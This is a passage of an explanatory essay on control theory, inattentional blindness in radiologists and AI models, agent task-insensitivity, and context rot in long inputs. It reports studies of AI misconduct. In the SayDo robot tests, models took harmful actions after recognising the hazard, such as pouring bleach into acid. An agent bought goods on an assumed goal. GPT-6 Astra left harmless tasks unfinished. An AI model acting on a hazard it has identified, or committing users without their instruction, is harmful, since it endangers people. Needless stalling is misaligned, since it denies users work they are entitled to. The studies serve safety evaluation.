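An agent that could touch the ball would not even need to avoid the disks. Suppose it has a camera accurate to 0.1 mm and can nudge the ball after each bounce. The error in the ball's estimated position grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, but measuring again brings it back to 0.1 mm. The agent can repeat this indefinitely without knowing where the ball will be 12 bounces later, even though its camera's error is a million times an atom's width.

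Commenters also gave the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold hot gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. One commenter argued that speed, good prediction and strong intervention can partly replace each other, so an agent that reacts very fast can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions. Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. An agent can also avoid a chaotic situation if a safe one serves its goals equally well, and then it doesn't need to learn anything about the chaotic one.

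Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* (2020) examines the same issue in an economic model. A decision-maker has to keep adapting to a changing world and receives new forecasts in every period. Sudden changes cost more than gradual ones. If the cost is the square of the distance moved, for example, moving 10 units at once costs 100, while moving 1 unit in each of ten periods costs 10 in total. Long-range forecasts help by allowing an early start, but Millner and Heyen found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. This is because the decision-maker gets better forecasts of the distant future as it approaches.

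Chaos is harder to avoid when someone else wants it. On some pinball machines, the ramps that skilled players rely on release extra balls after a few uses. Heninger guesses that designers added this feature to make the game unpredictable again. Rivals could similarly make an agent's situation unpredictable whenever it settles into a safe routine.

### How much information control needs

Control replaces a long forecast with a continuous supply of fresh measurements, so it has a tracking load of its own. The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum load. Suppose a quantity moves away from its target by a factor of a at each step unless something corrects it. If the controller knows that the quantity lies within a certain range, that range will be a times wider one step later. Receiving one of M possible messages can at best narrow the range to one part in M. The range stays under control only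 if M is larger than a, so the controller needs more than log₂(a) bits per step. For the pinball, where a is 5, this is about 2.3 bits per bounce.

Unpredictable shocks make the problem harder. Nair and Evans proved that if shocks can be of any size, a controller whose sensor has a fixed scale will eventually lose control of the quantity, however fine the scale. They also proved that an average of just over log₂(a) bits per step is enough if the number of bits can vary. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) showed that if the number of possible messages is fixed, the minimum number of messages is the next whole number above a. One bit is enough when a is below 2, meaning that errors less than double at each step.

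That bit can record which side of the target the quantity is on. If no shock is larger than 1 unit, this keeps the quantity within 4 units of its target when a is 1.5, and within 20 units when a is 1.9. The quantity can stray further as a gets closer to 2.

With several quantities, the required bits add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general formula, which Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, proved in a broad form. Each independent direction in which errors grow adds the log₂ of its growth factor, and directions in which errors shrink by themselves add nothing. The minimum load therefore depends on how many directions are unstable and how quickly errors grow in them, not on the size of the world.

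A large agent could plausibly keep track of many unstable quantities at once. A thousand independent quantities that each double every second require just over 1,000 bits per second, a tiny fraction of what a home internet connection carries. Some interventions remove the need for measurement entirely. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright without anyone measuring it, because the vibration stops small errors from growing.

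But the theorem counts only the bits that reach the controller, and it assumes they are encoded as usefully as possible. Producing one useful bit may require reading many sensors, just as the agent that needed a sum had to read every number in it. The theorem also assumes that the controller knows which quantities are unstable and how they behave. And the load still grows with the number of unstable quantities the agent controls.

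### When control fails

Control works poorly when the agent acts too late. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that communication delays may raise the data rate a controller needs but can't lower it. In the pinball example, if an agent can correct the ball only every fourth bounce, its error grows 625-fold between corrections, from 0.1 mm to about 6 cm, and it loses the ball. Faster thinking would help if thinking caused the delay, but not if the cause was a slow sensor or a machine that is slow to move.

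An agent can also be too weak to correct an error it measures perfectly. Suppose a quantity's distance from its target grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and the agent can reduce it by at most 10 units. At 20 units, growth adds 10 and the agent removes 10, so it can only hold the quantity there. At 21 units, the quantity drifts further away even if the agent pushes as hard as it can. The data-rate theorem doesn't cover this case because it places no limit on the agent's strength. Real systems are also rarely as simple as the ones in the basic theorem. *Invariance Properties* warns that in more complicated systems, keeping a quantity near its target and bringing it back from far away are fundamentally different problems.

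An agent can often hedge against what it can't control. One commenter suggested reducing hurricane damage by changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people live on the coast. This requires knowing roughly how common and how strong hurricanes are, but not predicting or steering any particular one. A planner who took those figures from the long AI forecasts could get the extremes wrong. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably, which leaves a hedger with no reliable figures.

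The reply is weakest for actions that an agent can't undo. The AEA's summary of Millner and Heyen's work gives the example of a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it if the weather turns bad two months later. The farmer needs a long-range forecast when planting, because a better one a month later will come too late.

Irreversible harm can also occur even when a guarantee of control holds. In Kostina's scheme, the controller checks at regular intervals whether a large shock has pushed the quantity out of range. If so, it stops correcting and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the quantity again. The proof guarantees that the typical size of the error stays bounded over time, but any single error may be very large. That is good enough if the quantity can stray and come back without lasting harm. But if the quantity is the pressure in a tank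 that bursts at a certain level, the tank may burst before the controller finds the pressure again.

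## Experiments on noticing what a task did not ask for

The data-rate theorem assumes that a controller knows which quantities to watch. When a task directs people's attention to one thing, they often fail to report something else in plain sight. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, and several researchers have tested AI models for something similar.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

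Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though eye-tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, reports that all 25 people without medical training missed it too.

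*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with a real danger instead of a gorilla, which they have no reason to look for. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules on a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across, and 33 of them missed the mass. Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss it. Another 30 radiologists saw the same scan with a list of possible abnormalities to tick, including a breast mass, and only one of them missed it.

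Expertise can make people more likely to miss things outside their task. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), fingerprint analysts and novices compared pairs of prints, and the last pair contained a hidden gorilla. When the gorilla filled most of a print, 9 of 20 novices noticed it but only 2 of 20 analysts did, although the analysts looked for about twice as long. The analysts were also much better at matching prints. Robson and Tangen suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore differences in pressure and ink, which the gorilla resembled. When the gorilla was small and at the edge of the print, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed it.

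The wider evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people notice unexpected objects. In a simulated traffic stop, about 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees spotted a gorilla in a chest X-ray, and experience made little difference. Hults and colleagues warn that most studies are small. The object has to be unexpected, so each participant can provide only one proper trial.

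### The inattentional gap in AI models

A similar test of language models in June 2026 produced a wide range of results. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of scans, each combining a lung nodule with a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. Each model received every description with each of three instructions. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, one told the model to report only the nodule, and one asked for all clinically significant findings.

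The third instruction established what a model could report. For each description, Shin defined the *inattentional gap* as:

Gap = report when asked openly − report when given the narrow task

A report counts as 1 and an omission as 0. Shin averaged the gap only over descriptions where the model had reported the danger when asked openly, so a model that could not recognise a collapsed lung would not count as having overlooked one.

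When asked openly, the first four models reported the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to mention nothing else, none of them reported it. Omissions were less frequent in 36 driving scenarios, where the task was to report on the vehicle in front and the other hazards were more conspicuous.

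These figures probably overstate the gap for the OpenAI models. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged all the answers, but they read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they would have missed a warning near the end of a long work-up. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and had the judges read the whole answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mentioned the danger in about 20% of cases but completed the requested work-up in about 90%.

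Shin also added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the same four models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned either object while counting. The two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, all four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of images. Two of the 12 original images turned out not to be X-rays and two others were duplicates, but removing them did not change the direction of any comparison.

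Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o omitted as much as its smaller version. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, never reported the danger under either narrow instruction. However, many of its responses were empty, leaving only 9 usable pairs of answers for the detailed work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, once calling it a finding "I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". It did so in 96% of cases even when the instructions said that any such mention would count as a failure. Results differed more between developers than between model sizes, which suggests that training matters more here than computing power.

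### Agents that keep to a familiar pattern

The models in Shin's experiment kept too closely to the task. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and continue a familiar sequence of actions when its task no longer calls for it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping trips. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and changed nothing else. The agent could take an action or ask the user a question.

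GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, acted without asking in 81% of its responses in the household simulation, 37% in the science one and 95% in the shop. Its choice depended heavily on whether recent events suggested an obvious next step. In the household simulation, it acted without asking 99.7% of the time when they did, such as when it stood in front of a closed safe with a phone in hand, and 29% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

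Acting without a task is not always a mistake. Opening a safe, for example, may be useful for several goals. But some actions committed the user to something. The agent Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, assumed the user wanted grey curtains because the agent itself had just clicked on "grey", and bought them.

In a second experiment, Liu's group gave agents a complete new task that made the next recorded action wrong. For example, if the old task was to buy something blue and the new one was to buy something red, clicking "blue" would be a failure to adapt. They tested seven smaller models at several points while training them on recorded examples of successful work. In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training went on. One model's new task was to put two phones in the safe. It restated the task correctly but then put the phone it was holding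 in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues think this happens because the models can learn to predict the next action in a recorded example without using the task description. If an agent in the examples always buys an item after choosing its colour and size, a model can learn to buy after those two choices without checking what the customer wanted. Internal measurements fit this explanation, since the models' attention to the task description fell during training while their attention to the latest observation rose. Attention here has its transformer meaning, the weight a network gives to each earlier piece of text.

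Agents also ignore information that would help them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by leaving a complete solution to the agent's task where the agent would probably come across it. In 97.5% of runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the agent gpt-oss-120b saw a note saying that a certain command would return the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and system administration tasks, three agents found the solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

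Narrow training had an effect like the one seen in fingerprint analysts. A model trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded at them on the first attempt more often than a model trained on a broader range of tasks (44% versus 35%), but it used the solution less often (3.7% versus 6.3%). Much stronger agents have since replaced all of these, so we can't infer much about current agents from the exact rates.

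### Current models in control of a robot

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested newer models in November, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In each of 11 tasks, something in the scene made an ordinary request dangerous. For example, the robot might be asked to pour a leftover liquid into a waste beaker when its records showed that the liquid was bleach and the beaker held acid. The request never mentioned the danger, but the model always had the information that revealed it. Alt presented every task in six ways, from a written question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm.

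Across six models, the share of dangerous episodes in which the model took the harmful action rose from 14% in the written version to 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from three models with publicly available weights. The rate for one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

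Alt's experiment differs from Shin's in that it measured harmful actions instead of missing reports and did not tell the models to ignore everything else. It still suggests that the omissions Shin found in GPT-5 need not appear in later models from the same company. It also shows that a safe answer in conversation is weak evidence that a model will behave safely while it is busy controlling something.

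### Three explanations for an omission

An agent may leave out a danger because it never processed it, and only in this case was it short of capacity. It may instead have processed the danger and judged it irrelevant, because it had a poor sense of what matters or cared about different things, like the agent that ignored the cellar. Or it may have noticed the danger and obediently left it out because the instructions seemed to call for that.

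A failure to process the object may explain why people miss it, but probably not fully. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) showed people a cross for a fifth of a second and asked which of its arms was longer. A red line also appeared at one side. Among those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64% correctly said which side the line was on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People were also reluctant to say they had seen something when they were unsure. So at least some of them had processed a little of what they denied seeing. However, such a brief display is very different from a scan that a radiologist can study at leisure.

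Obedience fully explains why the models left out the other finding when Shin told them to mention nothing else. Their omissions after a request for a detailed work-up of the nodule are harder to interpret, since they might have treated the other finding as irrelevant or as something the user didn't want to hear about. A shortage of capacity is unlikely in either case, because each description was short and the same models reported the danger from it when asked. Shin also varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, Claude Haiku 4.5 never reported the danger, but with three it did so 88% of the time. If the model had been short of capacity, extra questions should have made it miss the danger more often. Shin suggests that a single narrow question leads to a very short answer with no room for anything else. But the OpenAI models left out the danger regardless of the number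 of questions.

Alt's results distinguish better between the explanations, because a classifier checked what each model had written before it acted. In the two versions where the model controlled the robot step by step, it had flagged the hazard before 55% of its harmful actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, worked out that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas, decided to pour anyway and planned to mention the gas in its report. In another 13% of cases, the model mentioned the relevant fact but did not treat it as a hazard, which looks like a misjudgement of relevance. In the remaining 32%, it did not mention the hazard at all.

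Those silent cases could include real failures of processing. They were much rarer when the model gave a single answer, at 3% of harmful actions, which might mean that controlling the robot used up capacity. But the comparison is not quite fair, because in the step-by-step versions the classifier saw only what the model wrote up to the harmful action. Models also don't write down everything they work out. Claude Fable 5.2 had flagged the hazard in 151 of its 152 harmful episodes, so it almost always failed by not sticking to a judgement it had already made. Most of these episodes came after the operator had pressed it to continue.

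Engländer's agents provide the best evidence that extra processing can help. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used the solution rose from 11% to 37%. Its chance of using a file it had found also rose, from 18% to 46%, so the increase was not just from finding the file more often. In most runs where agents found the solution but did not use it, their reasoning never mentioned it, and they never rejected it as a trap. They could use the solution when it was in their instructions, so they either failed to process what they had seen or dismissed it without comment. We cannot tell which from the transcripts. In AppWorld, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

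A language model can reread the text when asked a follow-up question, so a correct answer shows only that it can process the danger now. A radiologist who has put the scan away has to answer from memory, so the same question can show whether they noticed the danger at the time. To find out whether the model did, researchers would need to look inside the network for signs that it had represented the danger while it was writing about the nodule.

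### What the remedies cost

Broader instructions cut the share of radiologists who missed the breast mass from 66% to 3%, and they got Shin's first four models to report nearly every danger in the written descriptions. But the radiologists' list named the abnormality, so someone had already thought to look for it. Shin's open instruction named no specific danger, but each description contained only one besides the nodule. An agent told to report everything important in a hospital's full records would first have to work out what is important.

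Broader answers also take longer to read. In Shin's test of output length, answers to the open instruction averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 189 for a single narrow question. Broader answers can also contain more false alarms. When asked to describe everything, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of chest images that had none, but it made no such errors when asked to count ribs. Broad instructions do not always work, either. Engländer's group told agents to investigate every file they discovered, which helped more than vaguer encouragement to be curious, but even with the best settings the agents ignored the solution in most runs.

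A second model can check for what the first left out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 GPT-4o mini's reports on 24 scans, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any missing critical findings. GPT-4o mini had reported none of the 24 hidden dangers, and Claude caught them all. On 24 descriptions with no hidden danger, Claude raised three false alerts but did not invent an acute condition in any of them. At that rate, a hospital that reads 1,000 harmless scans a day would get about 125 false alerts. The check also requires running the second model once for each report.

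Catching 24 out of 24 is not conclusive, because a reviewer that missed one danger in ten would still get a perfect score about 8% of the time. The 24 cases also involved only six kinds of danger. More fundamentally, the second model needs enough capacity to examine the entire input, and what it flags depends on its own criteria for what is critical. Adding a reviewer removes the limit when the input is a few sentences long, but when the input is too large for either model, the reviewer has the same problem. Hults and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals add reviewers with different goals or expectations, so that one person's job includes looking for what another has no reason to look for.

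Looking for longer does not seem to help people much. Wood and Simons (2019) found in *Now or never* that people who notice an unexpected object do so soon after it appears, and that keeping it visible two or three times as long hardly changes how many notice. Starting again helps AI agents more. In Engländer's study, one model used the solution in 50% of single attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, and at least once in ten attempts on 93% of tasks. In AppWorld the figures were 6% and 42%. If each Terminal-Bench attempt had had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would have succeeded on 99.9% of tasks, so the model must have persistently overlooked the solution on some of them. Ten attempts also take about ten times as much computing, and an agent cannot start again after an action it can't undo.

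Developers can also try to change what a model attends to through training. Liu and colleagues compare how surprising a recorded response is to the model under two different tasks:

Ratio = prediction error with a different task ÷ prediction error with the original task

If the model uses the task description, putting the book on the shelf should become more surprising when the task says to put it on the desk, so the ratio should be above 1. Their method penalises the model whenever training pushes the ratio below its starting value. This raised one small model's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated outdated actions less often. The method requires extra computing during training and worked only when the substitute task was similar to the original. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information,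 and none helped.

Training a model to be more careful can also keep it from finishing tasks it could do safely. GPT-6 Astra rarely did anything harmful in Alt's tests, but it left between 24% and 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished, often because it had stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. When there was a safe way to do a dangerous task, it used it in only 16% of the step-by-step episodes and declined or asked a question in the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 found the safe way 53% of the time. Finding it required examining the scene closely, but a model that always stops can avoid the accident without doing so.

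## Experiments on long inputs and long tasks

Shin's models read only a few sentences, so they almost certainly had room for all of the text. Agents also work with contracts, software projects and records of their own earlier work, which can run to hundreds of thousands of words. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. *Context rot* is the fall in a model's performance as its input grows longer, and it often begins well before the window is full.

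### How a transformer weighs its input

Most language models write one token at a time. To choose the next one, a transformer uses many small units called attention heads, which collect information from the text so far. Each head gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches the head's query, a list of numbers that the network computes from the latest text. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

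Weight of an item = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all items

In the last step of the transformer attention mechanism, the head uses these weights to average the information attached to the tokens and passes the result on.

Suppose one item scores 2 and two others score 0. The first gets 79% of the weight and the others get about 11% each. If there are a thousand others instead of two, the first item's weight falls to 0.7%, although its score hasn't changed.

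If an item leads n equal competitors by d points, its weight is e^d ÷ (e^d + n). It therefore needs a lead of ln n points to get half the weight, which is about 6.9 points against a thousand competitors and 13.8 against a million.

Longer inputs make it harder for a transformer to pick out one item, but this arithmetic doesn't prove that it must fail on them. The required lead rises by only 0.7 points each time the number of competitors doubles. Training can also give irrelevant text much lower scores. A million irrelevant tokens that each score 10 points below a real competitor together take only as much weight as 45 such competitors. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) cites proofs that the spreading of weight limits how sharply a transformer can pick out one item, but also corrections that multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. If an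 item leads a million equal competitors by 1 point, multiplying all the scores by 13.8 gives it half the weight.

Every head has its own set of weights, and the network does more computation for a longer text, so a small weight also doesn't mean the network has run out of attention in the wider sense.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, found signs of this pressure in a small model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it to follow a path through a list of links, where each point on the path had only one link leading out. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the share of steps the model got right fell from nearly all to about 20%. A few heads that specialise in finding relevant text still usually ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but gave it much less weight than before. Ye's group then used those heads to choose the most relevant tokens at each step, and raised their scores in every head.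 This improved the model's results on two harder tests by up to 25% in relative terms, with no retraining and little extra computing.

### Length, competition and the amount of work

A longer text usually contains more material that resembles the answer, so most tests don't show whether models do worse because of the length or because of the competing material. Liu separated the two by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and asking models for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words, or consisted of sentences in the same form about 51 different nouns. Liu tested five small models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

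Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. One model still answered at least 96% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of it. When the added text was instead made up of sentences in the same form as the correct one, the model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. The share of attention weight that selected heads placed on the correct sentence predicted failure far better than length did.

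But the nouns were drawn at random, so some of the competing sentences gave a different code for the same river. Nothing in the text showed which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. These contradictions caused most of the errors. In texts without one, the models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly, despite the similar sentences about other nouns. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu's experiment can't show whether similar but distinguishable sentences cause errors in long texts. Length can also lower accuracy in some other tasks. On a general knowledge test, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one model's score from 59% to 36%.

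How well a model handles a long text also depends on how much work the question requires. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compared three kinds of task. When a text doubles in length, using a single fact takes about the same work, classifying and counting every entry takes twice as much, and checking every pair of entries takes roughly four times as much. GPT-5, a 2025 model, could reliably find one phrase in a long text, but it scored 44% on counting tasks with 131,000 tokens and 0.1% on pair tasks with only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of what its window could hold. The text fit in the window, but the model couldn't do all the work in a single pass.

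*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured context rot across many more models. Roig's program created a database of invented facts and then wrote documents from it, so Roig knew the correct answers in advance. Some questions needed one document, some needed several, and some asked about people or things that didn't exist.

Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 did worse with the longer input. The median fall was 10.4 percentage points, and the largest was 28.3. Size helped little. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58% at the longer length, slightly less than a Qwen3 model with about a hundredth as many parameters. Some models' scores fell suddenly. GLM 4.6 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, it invented answers to 72% of the questions about things that didn't exist. Scores usually fell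 most on questions that combined several documents, which fits Zhang's distinction, since a longer input contained more documents to combine.

### Scores of newer models

These results are poor guides to how the strongest current models perform. In one widely used test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. Unlike Liu's contradictory codes, the requests can be told apart by their order. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists scores that Anthropic published early in 2026 for inputs of a million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%.

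*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model later in the year, gives scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens. On inputs half as long, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Models can now pick out one item among a few close competitors in about 750,000 words of text.

Tasks with more steps remain harder. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a close relative of its Fable 5 model, was tested with its context window filled by a network of linked items. According to Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's technical report, it scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to list the items that linked directly to a given one. When it had to follow several links outwards from a starting item, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. An older model, Opus 4.8, fell further on this second task, from 85.9 to 68.1.

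### Long searches

An agent that searches the web lengthens its own input, because it must reread every earlier query, page and line of reasoning at the next step. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models on hard research questions. The models had context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and their developers let outsiders read the models' reasoning.

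The model often stopped searching long before the window was full, giving either no answer or a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5 ended 53% of its searches this way and answered 35% correctly. Even on questions it usually got right, its failures often ended this way. Asking it up to twice to keep searching barely changed the figure.

Xia's group suspected that the record of failed attempts made agents less likely to keep searching. Searches with more unproductive steps were more likely to end early, even among searches of similar length. This is weak evidence, since hard questions would produce both unproductive steps and early endings. In a better test, the group replaced the accumulated text with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens. Early endings fell from 53% to 2%, so the long record probably caused them. Most of the searches that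 no longer stopped early still failed. Accuracy rose from 35% to 47%, but another 38% of searches now ended without any answer, mostly because they used up their turns.

When a model stops with most of its context window empty, its earlier text has affected its behaviour in a way that a larger window wouldn't fix. A larger window could make the problem worse by preserving more of the failures.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

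Long tasks also tend to make a model's errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues measured this in the "hot mess" study by splitting error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too high has bias but no variance, while one that gives a different reading each time but is right on average has variance but no bias. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on the probability the model gave each answer.

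The variance share of error rose with the number of actions, as it did with the length of reasoning. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele's group also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much less consistent in attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question, although accuracy was about the same. The same was true of programming tasks when models took more actions than usual. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but this doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that has become confused may also reason for longer.

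Giving the models larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved their accuracy and, in all but one model, slightly reduced the share of error that came from variance.

Model size had a mixed effect on consistency in the Qwen3 family. To study the effect of size under simpler conditions, Hägele's group trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

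A model's variance share can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 50 to 5 and variance falls from 50 to 15, the variance share rises from 50% to 75%, although total error falls by 80%.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If one attempt has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 12, the average of four independent attempts has a variance of 3, so total error falls from 16 to 7. Hägele's group found this pattern when they combined up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. Combining attempts also helped the search agents in Xia's study. Qwen3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 35% with single searches to 53% with a majority vote over eight searches. Ignoring searches that ended without a confident answer raised it to 62%.

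An agent could compare several plans this way before acting, but it couldn't pour a chemical eight times and keep the most common result.

Even if these trends hold for newer models, the study shows only that some errors on long tasks are unpredictable, not that a shortage of attention causes them. Inattention can cause consistent errors, which count as bias rather than variance. For example, an agent that never checks the cellar makes the same mistake every time. A lapse like the one on Flight 401 would count as variance only if the same crew would usually have noticed the altitude in time. Variance can also occur without inattention, since an agent that has read every relevant fact may still waver between two answers.

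### Summaries and outside memory

The most common way to continue a task that no longer fits in the context window is *compaction*. When the text reaches a set length, the model replaces the older text with a summary. Repeating this lets a task continue indefinitely, but each summary can lose details. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can leave out details about why an attempted fix failed. Its coding tool can instead let GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. Anthropic says that Fable 5 uses its own notes to improve its work and stays focused across millions of tokens.

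*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a more systematic version called Lossless Context Management. A database keeps every message and result word for word. As the context window fills, the software replaces the oldest messages with a summary and attaches a label that points to the originals. Later it can summarise the summaries, which keep their own labels. If the main agent needs an exact detail, it can search the originals or send a second agent to read them and report back.

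To process a large set of records, the agent writes one instruction, and the software applies it to each record in a separate model call, so the agent never has to hold all the records in its context window. The software checks that every reply has the right form, repeats calls that fail and saves the results in a file. An ordinary program can then count or sort the results.

Ehrlich and Blackman tested their own coding agent, Volt, on the counting tasks that Zhang had used. They compared Opus 4.6 by itself, in Claude Code and in Volt. Across lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, the model averaged about 46 points by itself, 70 with Claude Code and 75 with Volt. At a million tokens, it scored below 20 by itself, while Claude Code added 47 points and Volt added 51. Most of the benefit therefore came from having tools for handling text outside the window rather than from Volt's particular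 design. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute Volt's advantage on long inputs to its separate model calls for each record, so the test provides little evidence about how well Volt's summaries work.

### Splitting the input among further calls

Zhang and colleagues let the model decide how to divide the work. In their Recursive Language Model, the full text never enters the main model's window directly. The method has five steps:

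1. The software stores the text in a programming environment and tells the model how long it is and how it begins.
2. The model writes code to search the text, read parts of it or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on each piece, with a question about it.
4. The environment stores the replies, and the main model sees only a short extract of what its code prints.
5. The model writes more code until it has assembled an answer.

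The called model can be an ordinary one, or it can have an environment of its own and make further calls. Zhang's group compared this method with GPT-5 alone and with compaction:

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | With recursive calls, one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0% | 70.5% | 91.3% |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44% | 46% | 56% |
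| Finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 58% |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in its context window. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because the model that wrote the summaries was smaller than the one that answered the recursive calls. But the pair task shows a real weakness of summaries. Any entry may pair with any other, so a summary can safely omit little.

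Recursion accounted for only part of the gains. When the model could write code but not call other models, it still scored 44% on the pair task, since a program can compare thousands of entries without missing any. On the document task, a coding agent that kept the documents in files scored 94%, slightly more than the recursive method. Moving the text out of the context window seems to have mattered most in that task, while calls to other models helped more with entries that needed individual judgement.

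Deeper recursion has given conflicting results. Three levels of calls raised GPT-5's score on the pair task to 76%. But Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method with two other models and found that a second level made most results worse. Kimi K2 scored 87% on the counting task by itself, 60% with one level and 55% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% to 42% with one level, but it had scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format. On a simple search for a number in a text, its accuracy fell from 100% to 70% with two levels, and its average time rose from 4 seconds to almost 6 minutes. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, it once gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which weren't in the text. Wang tested each condition on only 20 questions, run once, so small differences mean little.

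*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that models with a fixed number of levels of recursion can solve no more than a single model that summarises as it goes, whereas unlimited levels give exponentially more computing power. The proof is about what a model could compute if it made no mistakes. A real model can make a mistake at any level and pass it upwards, and Wang's results suggest that this can outweigh the benefit of extra levels.

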